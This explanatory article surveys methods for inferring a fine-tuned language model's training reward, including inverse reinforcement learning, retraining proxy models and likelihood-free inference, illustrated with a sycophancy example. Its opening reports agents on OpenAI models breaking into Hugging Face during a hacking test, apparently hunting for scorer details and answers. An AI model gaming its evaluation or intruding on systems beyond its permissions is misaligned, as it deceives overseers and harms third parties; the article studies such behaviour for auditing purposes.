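# Testing what a fine-tuned language model was trained to want by re-running its training on a small scale

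## Rewards, fine-tuned models and the question of their goals

Companies that build large language models usually finish them with reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, a scoring rule grades them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that the kinds of response that score well become more likely. The finished model's objective is harder to establish than its behavior, because several objectives would often produce the same behavior. One proposed way to choose between them is to run the training again on smaller models, once for each objective that might explain the behavior.

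A case from July 2026 illustrates the difficulty. AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a hub for open-source AI technology, while taking a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. OpenAI at first described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution" and said they had broken in to get the test's answers. Three investigators from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI's offices. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they wrote that the agents seemed instead to be looking mainly for information about the scorer, the program that would decide whether the agents had passed.

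That judgement is more decisive than the numbers behind it. METR had an AI system read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour and tag every motive it found. It tagged 97 with an interest in the scorer and 89 with an interest in task solutions or other agents' recorded attempts, so at least 86 agents carried both tags. Asked for one main motive, the AI system chose the scorer for around 60 per cent of the agents and solutions or attempts for roughly 30 per cent. METR adds that the two motives were often ambiguous and that its staff had no time to check the labels in detail. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, called the AI analysis "very credulous" about the agents' own reasoning.

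An agent rewarded in training for passing tests can use both the answers and a way to get past the grader, and much of what it does will serve either purpose. Its behavior also depends on its beliefs. The agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts for signs of cheating, but as far as METR could tell, OpenAI ran no such check. Someone who did not know about that false belief would struggle to explain why the agents were interested in the scorer at all.

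It matters in practice which explanation is right. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on the forensic study of AI models, describes a starker version of the problem, in which investigators must determine whether a model caused harm by mistake or intentionally, and only a finding of intent would justify a serious and expensive response. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the agents' behaviour arose in training, which is where the search for an objective would naturally begin.

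### From pretraining to a reward

A language model starts with pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous collection of text from the tokens before it. The pretrained model can continue almost any text in almost any manner, of which a helpful assistant's is only one, so developers usually train it further on sample conversations. The resulting model, before any reinforcement learning, is the reference model. Like the models that come after it, it amounts to a policy, which is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt.

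Suppose a user writes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and asks what the model thinks, and the reference model agrees with this false claim in 20 per cent of its responses and corrects it in the rest.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback changes those percentages by way of people's judgements. Raters see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. They could never grade every response that a long training run produces, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. It gives each response a number r, and a standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the gap between two numbers into the probability that a rater picks response A over response B:

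P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If responses A and B have equal scores, the predicted probability that raters pick A is 50 per cent. It rises to about 73 per cent if A scores 1 point higher than B, and to about 88 per cent if A scores 2 points higher. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the raters' actual choices. If raters even slightly prefer responses that tell the user he is right, agreement will earn a higher score, although nobody wrote a rule to reward it.

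Someone has to construct the reward used to train a language model, whereas a board game's rules supply the score. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, treat the need to build this reward from human data as a main difference between language-model training and conventional reinforcement learning. The reward need not come directly from people. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, used an existing classifier of toxic language instead of human raters. Their model wrote 20-token continuations and received more reward the less toxic the classifier judged them to be.

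Whatever the source of the reward R, training commonly aims to make the following quantity as large as possible:

J(π) = E[R] − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

Here π is the policy being trained and π_ref is the reference model, which stays frozen. E[R] is the average reward of the responses that π generates to the training prompts. KL(π‖π_ref), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from the reference model. It is estimated by sampling many responses from π, dividing the probability π gives each response by the probability π_ref gives it, and averaging the logarithms of these ratios. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and large when π often generates responses that the reference model would almost never generate. The weight β determines how strongly moving away is penalized, and the whole second term is called the KL penalty. Developers include it because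 reward models make mistakes and are least reliable on text unlike their training data. Without the penalty, the policy can drift into strange text that happens to score well.

The Great Wall prompt illustrates the trade-off, with a reward of 1 for agreeing and 0 for correcting, and the reference model's 20 per cent as the starting point.

| Share of responses that agree | Average reward | KL from reference model | J at β = 0.1 | J at β = 1 |
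|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (reference model) | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.12 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.61 | 0.84 | −0.61 |

At β = 0.1 the penalty is so small that the best policy agrees every time. At β = 1 the best policy agrees in about 40 per cent of its responses, and one that always agreed would score lower, after the penalty, than the unchanged reference model. The same reward can therefore produce a model that flatters occasionally or one that never contradicts anybody. An investigator who sees only the finished model sees the combined effect of R, β and the reference model.

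### What "the objective" can mean

The model under investigation, or target model, might flatter users by calling weak business plans brilliant and confirming their false claims. A question about its objective could then have three different answers, and much confusion comes from mixing them up.

The question may concern the training reward, the score that the target model's real training raised. For the flattering model, this score was the reward model's output. Outsiders generally cannot see it. The developer can compute it for any response but may still be unable to say which qualities raise it, because the reward model is a large network fitted to thousands of small judgements. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) describes this opacity as a key limitation of current practice.

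The question may instead concern any reward that would explain the behaviour, in the sense that training on it would produce a model like this one. A scoring rule proposed as such an explanation is a candidate reward. For example, a model might flatter users because training rewarded agreement with whatever opinion the user states, or praise, or a warm tone. In most conversations these rules give high scores to the same responses, but they can differ. If a user posts her own poem and says it is terrible, a reward for agreement favours criticising the poem, while a reward for praise favours defending it. A candidate reward can therefore match the training reward in every ordinary comparison and still differ from it in cases that nobody thought to test.

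The model's goal is whatever the model itself pursues, including in situations unlike its training. The flattering model might pursue the user's approval. It might instead pursue high marks from whatever is grading it, in which case it would stop flattering once it had reason to think the grader disliked flattery. Or it might have no real goal, only a habit of agreeable phrasing. The same training run, with the same reward, could produce any of the three, and experiments have given some evidence that models' goals do differ from their training rewards.

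Published work often blurs this last distinction. Bou and colleagues present their method as a way to verify what language models "are truly trying to achieve". But their final check compares a model trained on the inferred reward with one trained on the real reward, so success is evidence about the training reward. In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) likewise write of the reward signals that models "internalize", and they too support their inferred reward by training a model on it. An investigator could recover the flattering model's training reward perfectly and still not know which of the three possible goals, if any, the model has.

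### Reading a reward off behaviour

Reinforcement learning uses a reward to produce behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning reverses this by inferring, from observed behaviour, a reward that could have produced it. Robotics researchers have used the method since before modern language models existed to recover preferences from demonstrations. Training a reward model on human feedback involves a similar inference from the raters' judgments. *IR$^3$* (2026) applies the method to language models that have already been trained, to look for rewards they have learned to exploit, and notes that it has seen limited use for this kind of auditing.

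The inference needs a bridge between reward and behaviour, and the bridge is an assumption. In the Bayesian version that Steinhardt and Evans set out in an essay on the method's pitfalls, the investigator begins with some prior probability for each possible reward and multiplies it by the probability of the observed actions given that reward:

P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(R) × P(behaviour | R)

The last factor requires a theory of how an agent with reward R acts. The usual choice is noisy optimality, in which the agent takes the best action most often and other actions less often the worse they are. Assuming perfect optimality would be too strict, because a single mistake would rule out the true reward. When actions have predictable results, the probability of a course of action under noisy optimality is proportional to e raised to its total reward, as Levine (2018) derives in *Reinforcement Learning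 and Control as Probabilistic Inference*. An option worth one unit less is chosen about 37 per cent as often, and one worth three units less about 5 per cent as often.

If the target model agrees in 80 per cent of its responses to the Great Wall prompt, agreement is four times as common as correction, so by this rule its reward must be higher by the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.4. This calculation assumes that without any reward the model would have agreed and corrected equally often. Levine acknowledges this simplification and points out that any other starting tendency can be included in the reward. For a fine-tuned language model, that starting tendency is substantial. If the reference model already agreed 80 per cent of the time, the training might not have rewarded agreement at all, yet the method would still assign it a reward of 1.4. Investigators can correct this particular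 error by comparing the target model with the reference model, and the penalised objective has an exact solution that includes the reference model.

Other faults, such as misspecification, are harder to repair. A model of behaviour is misspecified when its assumptions do not hold for the system it is applied to. Steinhardt and Evans show how badly this can distort inference with the example of Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task, cares about it, and leaves it until the last day. They ran inverse reinforcement learning on her choices with the standard assumption of noisy optimality. After six days of waiting, the algorithm assigned a very high probability to her valuing the finished task less than the effort it would take. When she did the work on day nine, the algorithm attributed the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate returned roughly to where it had started. A second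 version, which allowed for the possibility that Alice gives too much weight to immediate effort, never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

A theory can predict behaviour accurately and still be wrong about the goal behind it. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a person who does 99 days of boring work for the sake of something important on day 100. The theory that she enjoys boring work predicts her behaviour correctly on 99 of the 100 days.

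A fine-tuned model is in one respect a better subject than Alice, because its training actually pushed it towards a reward and penalized it for moving away from a known starting point. But the training process can fail to bring a model to the noisy optimum in several ways.

Training can reinforce only the responses that the policy writes. Suppose that the reward would have been highest for a tactful correction, one that credits the user's curiosity and then gives the facts, but that the reference model almost never produced one. Training would then have reinforced mostly blunt corrections or agreement, and if agreement scored higher, the model would have learned to agree. An observer who assumes noisy optimality would infer from the missing tactful corrections that they scored low, when they would have scored highest. Steinhardt and Evans describe the general form of this error, in which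 an observer who overestimates what an agent is able to do concludes that the agent places a high value on not doing it.

Developers often stop training well before the model reaches the best attainable policy, so the strength of a habit depends on the length of the run as well as the size of the reward. Because a model uses the same weights for every subject, rewarding warmth on customer-service prompts may make it agree with false claims about history, even if such agreement was never rewarded. A model may also agree with a false claim because it has not learned that the claim is false, and an observer who assumes it has will mistake the error for flattery.

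Writing each of these effects into the formula for P(behaviour | R) would require a more precise theory of how training shapes large networks than anyone has. The proposal replaces the assumed link between reward and behaviour with actual training runs. To simulate the target model's training under each candidate reward, the investigator fine-tunes a proxy model that is smaller or needs less compute, then favours the reward whose proxy behaves most like the target.

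## The case for testing a reward by training on it

The claim that a model flatters users because training rewarded agreement is causal, and an investigator can test it by training the same reference model in the same way on a reward for agreement. If the claim is right, the resulting model should flatter users about as often and in much the same manner. If ten such runs all produce models that politely correct their users, the explanation is wrong or incomplete. A training-run simulation carries out this test on a proxy model. It rests on the principle that a reward explains a model's behaviour only if training on that reward produces the behaviour. A reward that passes this test may still be the wrong explanation, because another reward may produce the same behaviour.

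Even this modest requirement rules out rewards that inverse reinforcement learning can accept. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Summary Data*, mention the degenerate case of a reward that is zero everywhere, under which any behaviour is optimal. When a simulation trains a proxy on this reward, only the KL penalty affects the result, and the policy that does best under that penalty is the reference model. The proxy would therefore keep the habits it started with and would not match a target model whose habits had changed.

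The simulation can also reproduce the training failures that mislead an observer who assumes noisy optimality. If the proxy model, like the reference model, almost never writes a tactful correction, its training cannot reinforce tact, and even a reward that scores tact highest will produce blunt corrections or agreement. Comparing the two models therefore does not rule out the true reward. If the simulated training resembles the real one, it can also reproduce the effects of early stopping and the spread of a habit from customer-service prompts to history questions.

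### Shimi's proposal

A version of the idea appeared in *Focus*, which Adam Shimi posted on the forum LessWrong on 3 June 2020. Shimi considers what it means for a system to be directed towards a goal. A common answer is that treating the system as having the goal lets an observer predict its behaviour. Some people add that the observer should predict that the system will succeed. Shimi tests this addition on AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. AlphaGo would consistently lose to AlphaZero, a stronger program, but it would be odd to conclude that it had stopped playing to win.

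Shimi therefore wanted a definition that did not depend on competence. He proposed comparing a system with all the policies that a reinforcement learning algorithm could produce when given a goal as its reward and various amounts of resources, rather than with the best possible policy for that goal. The closer the system's policy is to this set, the more focused on the goal the system would be. A weak Go program could then be strongly focused on winning, because a short training run that rewarded winning would produce a similar program.

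One objection is that Shimi's example algorithm, SARSA, learns differently from a language model. In its simplest form, SARSA keeps a separate table entry for every situation, so what an agent learns in one situation changes nothing in any other. Training a large neural network on one situation routinely changes its behavior in others. Policies from a table-based algorithm would be a poor standard for judging a language model, so the simulation has to use the same kind of network and training as the target.

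Shimi also tentatively proposed a way to test whether an inferred reward predicts what a specific system does. The only published test he had found checks whether the inferred reward can be used to train a policy to do the task. Researchers who know the true reward train a policy on the inferred one and measure how well the policy scores on the true one. Even if it scores well, the inferred reward may not predict the behaviour of the original system, which may perform badly in ways that a newly trained policy does not. Shimi suggested training on the inferred reward from many different initial conditions, mixing the resulting policies into one that gives a probability for each action in each situation, and comparing those probabilities with what the system does. He asked whether anyone had already done something similar.

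Mixing the policies can hide differences between the runs. Suppose that five runs on a reward for agreement give models that agree with false claims in 90, 85, 20, 88 and 92 per cent of their responses. The mixture agrees in 75 per cent. A target model that agrees in 75 per cent would match the mixture although none of the five runs came close to that rate, and a target at 90 per cent would look like a poor match although one run had the same rate. The target model comes from a single run, so it makes more sense to compare it with the runs one at a time.

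### Inference without a formula for the likelihood

Statisticians already make this comparison run by run with a family of methods called likelihood-free inference, whose most popular form is approximate Bayesian computation. They use these methods for processes that a computer can simulate but whose probabilities nobody can calculate. *Likelihood-Free Inference with Deep Gaussian Processes* (Aushev, Heinonen and colleagues, 2021) applies them to the spread of tuberculosis in the San Francisco Bay Area, among other cases. A program can generate an artificial outbreak from four epidemiological quantities, but no usable formula gives the probability of one exact pattern of cases. The method therefore compares the program's output with the observed cases through summaries, such as the number of clusters of related cases and the size of the largest cluster.

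Fine-tuning is a process of this kind. The factor P(behaviour | R) in Bayes' rule has no workable formula for a large network, but anyone with enough computing power can choose a reward R, train a network on it, and observe how the network behaves. For a language model, the procedure is as follows.

1. Draw a candidate reward at random, with chances equal to the candidates' prior probabilities.
2. Fine-tune the proxy model on that reward, using a new seed (the number that fixes the random choices of one training run).
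3. Give the trained proxy a set of test prompts and sample its responses.
4. Reduce the responses to a few behavioural statistics, such as the share that agree with a user's false claim.
5. Compute the discrepancy Δ, which is the distance between these statistics and the target model's.
6. Accept the candidate if Δ is below a tolerance ε, and reject it otherwise.
7. Return to the first step, and stop when the budget runs out.

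The accepted draws approximate the posterior distribution, that is, the probability of each candidate after taking the evidence into account. A candidate enters the procedure with probability P(R) and survives with probability P(Δ ≤ ε | R), so among the survivors

P(R | accepted) ∝ P(R) × P(Δ ≤ ε | R)

This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with an acceptance rate in place of the missing likelihood formula. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski show that the replacement is exact if the tolerance is zero and the discrepancy is zero only when the simulated and observed data are identical. In practice, almost no simulation reproduces the data exactly, so a zero tolerance would reject nearly everything. A positive tolerance makes the method usable but the result approximate, and reducing the data to statistics loses any information the statistics do not capture.

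Drawing candidates at random and accepting or rejecting each one wastes most of the runs, because many candidates turn out to be far from acceptable. That is tolerable when a simulation takes a millisecond, but when it involves training a network, the investigator will want to learn from the rejected runs too. The usual way is to fit a surrogate model, a statistical model that takes little compute and predicts the discrepancy of untried candidates from the discrepancies of those already tried. The standard choice is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar candidates have similar discrepancies. For any candidate θ, it gives an expected discrepancy m(θ) and a variance v(θ), which grows as θ gets further from the candidates already tried.

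The next candidate to train on is the one with the lowest value of

A(θ) = m(θ) − η√v(θ)

where η is a number that the investigator sets. Suppose that the surrogate predicts a discrepancy of 10 for one candidate, give or take 1, and of 14 for another, give or take 5. With η = 2, the scores are 8 and 4, so the next run goes to the second candidate, despite its worse expected result, because it could turn out to be much better. With η = 0.5, the scores are 9.5 and 11.5, and the run goes to the safer candidate. After the run, the investigator adds the new discrepancy to the data, refits the surrogate and chooses again. At the end the surrogate supplies the acceptance rates as well, by giving the probability that each candidate's discrepancy falls below the tolerance. Aushev and colleagues credit Gutmann and Corander with the combination, and report that it brought the number of simulations needed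 down to a few hundred.

A surrogate needs candidates that lie on some scale, so that "similar" has a meaning. Rewards for agreement, for praise and for warmth are three separate items on a list, and a result for one allows no prediction about the others. An investigator can get round this by considering mixtures such as

R = w₁ · agreement + w₂ · praise + w₃ · warmth

and searching over the three weights. This also allows for the likely case in which the real reward model paid for all three qualities to different degrees.

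### Two precedents in small worlds

Researchers have done this kind of search with a full reinforcement learning run inside every step, though on agents far simpler than language models. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski introduce their version with the example of a commuter who can take several routes to work and cares about the scenery. They ask what an observer who knows only the length of the commute can infer about the commuter's tastes. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning cannot be used here because it requires observations of the route.

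Their first test modelled the commute as a square grid. An agent starts at a random cell on the edge and earns a large reward for reaching the centre. Each step carries a penalty of 0.05, and certain types of terrain add a further penalty. The observer sees only where each journey began and how many steps it took, and has to infer the extra penalty for each type of terrain. The method trains an agent from scratch for every set of penalties it tries, using Q-learning, an algorithm that improves its estimates of each action's long-run value through trial and error. Training takes 2,000 episodes for every cell of the grid's width, or 18,000 on a grid nine cells wide. The search tried 200 sets of penalties when there were two types of terrain and 600 when there were three.

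On small grids, Kangasrääsiö and Kaski could check the result against an exact calculation, which adds up the probabilities of all possible routes. Over 30 repetitions, they found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the exact method and the two approximate ones, and all three did better than random guesses. The exact method became impractical as the grid grew, because the number of possible routes rises exponentially with their length. Even on the small grids, they had to leave journeys of more than 12 steps out of the comparison.

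In one example described as representative, the data determined the ratio of the two terrain costs well but left their overall size uncertain. Similarly, for language models, doubling both the reward and the weight β doubles the whole training objective and leaves the best policy unchanged, so the most we can learn from behaviour at the optimum is the size of the reward relative to β.

For the second test, Kangasrääsiö and Kaski used data from real people searching for an item in a drop-down menu. They modelled each person as an agent that loses a point for every millisecond, gains 10,000 for finding the item or for correctly giving up when it is missing, and loses 10,000 for giving up when it is there. The unknowns were the length of each glance, the time needed to select an item, and the probability of remembering the menu's layout. Because the agent loses points as time passes, the two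 durations act as parameters of the reward. They tried 1,000 combinations of values, each with 5 million simulated menu sessions of training, or 5 billion sessions in all.

The discrepancy measure used only the averages and spreads of the completion times. The best-fitting agent matched people's completion times well and their eye movements, which were not used in the fit, less well.

| Average per search | Simulated agent | People | Used in the fit |
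|---|---|---|---|
| Time, item missing | 430 ms | 470 ms | yes |
| Time, item present | 980 ms | 970 ms | yes |
| Eye movements, item missing | 1.4 | 1.9 | no |
| Eye movements, item present | 3.1 | 2.2 | no |

When the item was present, the simulated agent took almost exactly as long as people did but moved its eyes about 40 per cent more often. Anyone who compared only the times would have thought the model nearly perfect. This is a reason to leave some behavioural statistics out of the fit when testing a language model, and to check whether the best-fitting candidate predicts them too.

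The menu experiment also shows an advantage of studying fine-tuned models rather than people. Nobody knows whether people learn to search menus by anything like Q-learning, so the solver inside the loop is itself a hypothesis, and a bad fit might be due to the wrong solver. We know that a fine-tuned language model was trained by reinforcement learning on some reward, and the developer has a record of the algorithm.

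The second precedent deals with the problem that one reward can lead to several behaviours. Aushev and colleagues used a small planning task called Navigation World, in which an agent crosses a map of coloured tiles to reach a goal. Each of five colours carries its own reward, and the observer has to infer all five. For every set of five values it tries, the method trains a Q-learning agent for 8,000 episodes, records five journeys, and summarises them by number of turns, number of steps and total reward. The discrepancy is the straight-line distance between these summaries and those of the observed agent. The true values were 0, −1, −1, −5 and −10, and the search initially allowed each to lie anywhere between −20 and 0.

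A complete search called the simulator 200 times, which took 1.6 million training episodes in total. The first 100 calls used values drawn at random from the prior, and the surrogate chose the values for the other 100. For comparison, Aushev and colleagues built reference posteriors by plain rejection sampling. They ran 10⁸ simulations, half a million times as many as the search used, and kept the 0.1 per cent with the lowest discrepancy.

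The agent always started in the same cell, but identical rewards still led it along different routes, for two reasons. First, several routes across the map could be equally good, and which one the agent settled on depended on how its training was initialised. Second, the agent learned in a world where every move succeeded but was then run in one where it could slip into a neighbouring cell. After a slip, it might take a different route and collect a different total.

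This can make an ordinary Gaussian process inaccurate, because it describes each candidate's discrepancies with a single bell curve. If a reward's runs have a discrepancy of 2 half the time and 18 the other half, the bell curve centres on 10, a value no run produces. With a tolerance of 3, the true acceptance rate is 50 per cent, but the curve gives about 19 per cent. A search that compared average discrepancies would prefer a reward whose runs all had a discrepancy of 6, even though none of those runs would be accepted.

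Aushev and colleagues replaced the ordinary surrogate with a deep Gaussian process, which chains several Gaussian processes together and adds a random input, so that its predictions for one candidate can form two separate clusters. They based both the search and the final estimate on the lowest 30 per cent of the predicted discrepancies. Over 1,000 repetitions, the deep surrogate's posterior was closer to the reference, at a distance of 1.24 to 1.29, compared with 1.67 to 1.70 for the ordinary surrogate's. Two methods based on neural networks did worse than both, even with 1,000 simulations. The distance measures how much probability would have to be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. It is given as a multiple of the smallest distance observed, so readers can rank the methods but can't tell how close any of them came in absolute terms. The ordinary surrogate did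 better in the tuberculosis case, where each setting tends to give one pattern of outcomes.

Looking only at the lowest discrepancies also discards evidence about which reward probably produced the target model. A reward that matches the target in a third of its runs can score about as well as one that matches in every run, whereas plain acceptance would give the second reward three times as much weight.

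### Carrying the procedure over to a language model

The loop stays the same when the agent is a language model, but it requires several choices that were easy in the grid worlds. So far, Bou et al. and Patel et al. have trained language models on rewards they had already inferred by other means. This checks a single answer by retraining, which requires less than searching among candidates.

Each candidate has to be a rule that a computer can apply to thousands of responses. "Training rewarded flattery" is too vague to train on, so it has to become something like "A grader model scores each response from 0 to 10 for praise of the user's work", though the grader's own quirks then become part of the candidate. Each candidate also needs a prior probability, and any reward left off the list has a prior of zero. The posterior probabilities always add up to 1, so some candidate will look most probable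 even if the true reward isn't on the list. Few runs coming within the tolerance under any candidate is the warning sign that this has happened.

A candidate should also include the training settings that shape the outcome. In the Great Wall example, the best policy agrees in about 40 per cent of its responses if β is 1 and in nearly all of them if β is 0.1. A target model that agrees in 80 per cent would imply a β of about 0.36. An investigator who tried the correct reward only with β at 1 and 0.1 would reject it both times. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski's method treats all unknown quantities alike, whether or not they belong to the reward, so it can infer β along with the reward.

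Which candidate rewards the test can tell apart depends on the prompts. To separate a reward for agreement from a reward for praise, the prompts must include cases where the two conflict, such as when a user calls her own poem terrible. *Quantifying Differences In Reward Functions* (2020) objects to judging rewards by the policies trained on them, partly because such a test covers only the environment used, and the same reward may encourage very different behaviour in a slightly different one. A match on the investigator's prompts is therefore evidence only about similar prompts.

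The statistics summarize the responses as numbers, and the discrepancy combines those numbers into a single distance, which requires weights. In the tuberculosis case, the discrepancy used eight summaries. The number of clusters had a weight of 1, while the share of clusters containing exactly two cases had a weight of 250, presumably because a share can never exceed 1 and would otherwise have had little effect compared with the counts. The same problem arises for a language model if an investigator combines the average length of a response in words with the share of responses that flatter. Without weights, a difference of 30 words would far outweigh any difference in that share.

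The tolerance also needs a basis. A very loose tolerance lets every run pass, which leaves the posterior equal to the prior, while a very tight one rejects everything. One natural lower limit is the noise in the statistics. A share near 50 per cent, estimated from 400 independent responses, has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, so a tolerance of 1 point would reject many proxies that were exactly right. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski set the tolerance at the lowest discrepancy that the surrogate predicted for any candidate, because this was the best their model could do. That is reasonable when the true reward is surely among the candidates, but it guarantees that at least one candidate will look acceptable. An investigator who wants to be able to reject the whole list should therefore fix the tolerance beforehand.

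Last, the investigator chooses a proxy model, which must be small enough to train many times but similar enough to the target for its results to be informative. These requirements conflict. Each candidate in the search needs a complete fine-tuning run, unless the investigator uses a method that avoids retraining.

### An invented example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that in 62 per cent of its responses the target model agrees with users' false claims, and in 35 per cent it praises poems that their authors have just criticised. The investigator considers three equally likely rewards, for agreement, for praise and for a warm tone, and trains ten proxies on each, all with different seeds. Because the priors are equal, training ten proxies per reward can replace drawing candidates at random. The discrepancy is the straight-line distance between a proxy's two percentages and the target's,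 and the tolerance is 8 points.

One proxy trained on agreement ends up at 58 and 40 per cent, off by 4 and 5 points. Its distance is √(16 + 25), or 6.4, so the investigator accepts it. One proxy trained on praise ends up at 50 and 60 per cent, at a distance of about 28, so the investigator rejects it. After all thirty runs, 6 of the agreement proxies, 1 of the praise proxies and none of the warmth proxies have passed.

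| Candidate reward | Accepted runs out of 10 | Prior × acceptance rate | Posterior | Posterior after adding 0.1 to each rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 6 | 0.200 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Praise | 1 | 0.033 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Warmth | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

Dividing each product by their sum, 0.233, gives the posterior. Agreement is six times as probable as praise, which is the ratio of their accepted runs.

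Taken literally, the zero for warmth rules out that candidate whatever later evidence shows, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. Ten failures cannot justify that much certainty. If a warmth reward produced a match in one run out of ten, as praise appears to, all ten runs would still fail about 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰). Even if the true rate were 26 per cent, all ten would fail about one time in twenty. The number of seeds needed to settle the matter depends on how much the runs differ from one another.

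Kangasrääsiö and Kaski met the same problem in the version of their method that estimates probabilities by sampling. If none of the N simulated journeys could have produced an observation, its estimated probability was zero, and a single zero would have ruled out the candidate. They therefore added 1/N to the estimated probability of every observation, a correction that shrinks as N grows. Adding 1/10 to each acceptance rate in the example gives the last column of the table, where warmth has a probability of 0.10 and agreement drops from 0.86 to 0.70. Such a large shift from a small correction is a sign that thirty runs have established little.

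More runs will not help if all ten went wrong for the same reason. *Quantifying Differences In Reward Functions* also objects that when a policy trained on a reward behaves badly, the behaviour alone does not show whether the reward was wrong or the training failed to optimise it. The warmth proxies might have missed the target because warmth was never what training rewarded, or because the learning rate was too low to make them any warmer. The investigator can look into this by tracking the candidate reward during each run. If the proxies' warmth scores barely moved, the zero reflects the training set-up and is not evidence about the target model. It is strong evidence against warmth only if the scores rose as they should at several values of β and the proxies still did not behave like the target.

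## The case for inferring the reward from the model's outputs

In simulation, an investigator trains a model on a candidate reward to see what behaviour that reward would produce. For the penalised objective J, the investigator can derive this behaviour algebraically, because the policy that maximises J has an exact formula. If the target model's training reached that policy, the investigator can also use the formula to infer the reward from the finished model, without training anything.

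### The formula for the best policy

Take a single prompt. For each possible response y, let R(y) be its reward and π(y) its probability under the policy. The objective is then a sum over responses:

J(π) = Σ π(y) · [R(y) − β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y))]

Now build a new policy, π*, by multiplying each response's probability under the reference model by e^(R(y)/β) and dividing by a number Z that makes the results add up to 1:

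π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(R(y)/β) / Z

Solving this for the reward gives R(y) = β · log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β · log Z. If we put that expression in place of R(y) in the objective, the reference model's probabilities cancel and leave

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π‖π*)

The first term is the same for every policy, and the divergence is lowest when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats this as an application of Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, e^(R/β) as the evidence and π* as the posterior, which training tries to approximate. Training can give poor results because the reward did not express what people wanted or because the policy never got close to π*, but only the second problem threatens the inference of a reward from outputs.

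Suppose the reference model flatters the user in 10 per cent of its answers, so the odds of flattery are 1 to 9. A bonus of 1 for flattery with β = 0.5 multiplies those odds by e², or about 7.4, which raises the share to 45 per cent. A bonus of 2 with β = 1 also multiplies them by e² and gives the same share. An investigator who knows the shares of 10 and 45 per cent can calculate only that the bonus is twice β.

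The general version of this calculation is the equation for the reward, which *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) writes out for a prompt x and a response y:

R(x, y) = β · log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

The last term depends on the prompt but not on the response, so it cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt. The investigator runs each response through both models, adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens under each, and subtracts the reference model's total from the target model's to get the log ratio. If one response scores −40 under the target model and −43 under the reference model, its log ratio is 3. If another scores −52 and −51, its log ratio is −1, so the first response earned 4β more reward than the second.

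If the target model agrees with a false claim exactly as often as the reference model did, the log ratio is zero, so a habit from before reinforcement learning does not show up as a reward.

The relation holds by construction for models trained with DPO, the method introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). DPO skips the separate reward model and adjusts the policy until its log ratios predict which response the raters preferred. The trained model's log ratio is therefore the implicit reward that DPO fitted.

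But the formula returns a reward for any pair of models, whether or not a reward caused the difference between them. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) recovers a token-by-token reward from a model that had only learned to imitate sample responses. That reward may be useful for further training, but the model was not trained on it or any other reward. If an investigator uses a reference model from too early in training, the inferred reward will therefore mix the effects of imitation with those of reinforcement learning.

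### Testing a candidate by reweighting

An investigator with a candidate reward in mind can also use the formula to predict what the best policy for that reward would do. The investigator draws responses from the reference model, scores each with the candidate reward, weights each by e^(R/β), and computes weighted averages.

Of 1,000 responses from the reference model in the flattery example, 100 are flattering. With a bonus of twice β, each flattering response gets a weight of about 7.4, and each of the other 900 gets a weight of 1. The flattering responses then make up 739 of the total weight of 1,639, or 45 per cent, as before.

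The same 1,000 responses can test other candidates. Suppose that 300 of them have a warm tone, including 60 of the 100 that flatter. A bonus of twice β for warmth would raise the share of flattery to only 17 per cent. No bonus, however large, could raise it above 20 per cent, because only 60 of the 300 warm responses flatter. If the target model flatters 45 per cent of the time and its training reached the best policy, a reward for warmth alone cannot explain that rate at any value of β. Repeated training runs could only make that conclusion likely, and each β would need a new set of runs.

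The method fails when the target model has moved far from the reference model. The average of log(π*/π_ref) over the best policy's responses is KL(π*‖π_ref), so a typical response from the best policy is about e^KL times rarer in the reference model, and the number of samples needed grows at roughly the same rate. In the flattery example, the divergence is 0.4 nats (the unit of divergence when the logarithm is natural), and e^0.4 is about 1.5. At 10 nats the investigator needs about 22,000 samples, and at 20 nats about 5 × 10⁸. With far fewer samples, a few high-scoring responses receive almost all the weight, so the prediction depends on which ones happened to be sampled.

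Long responses reach these values easily because the divergence adds up over tokens. An average of 0.02 nats per token comes to 10 nats after 500 tokens and 20 after 1,000.

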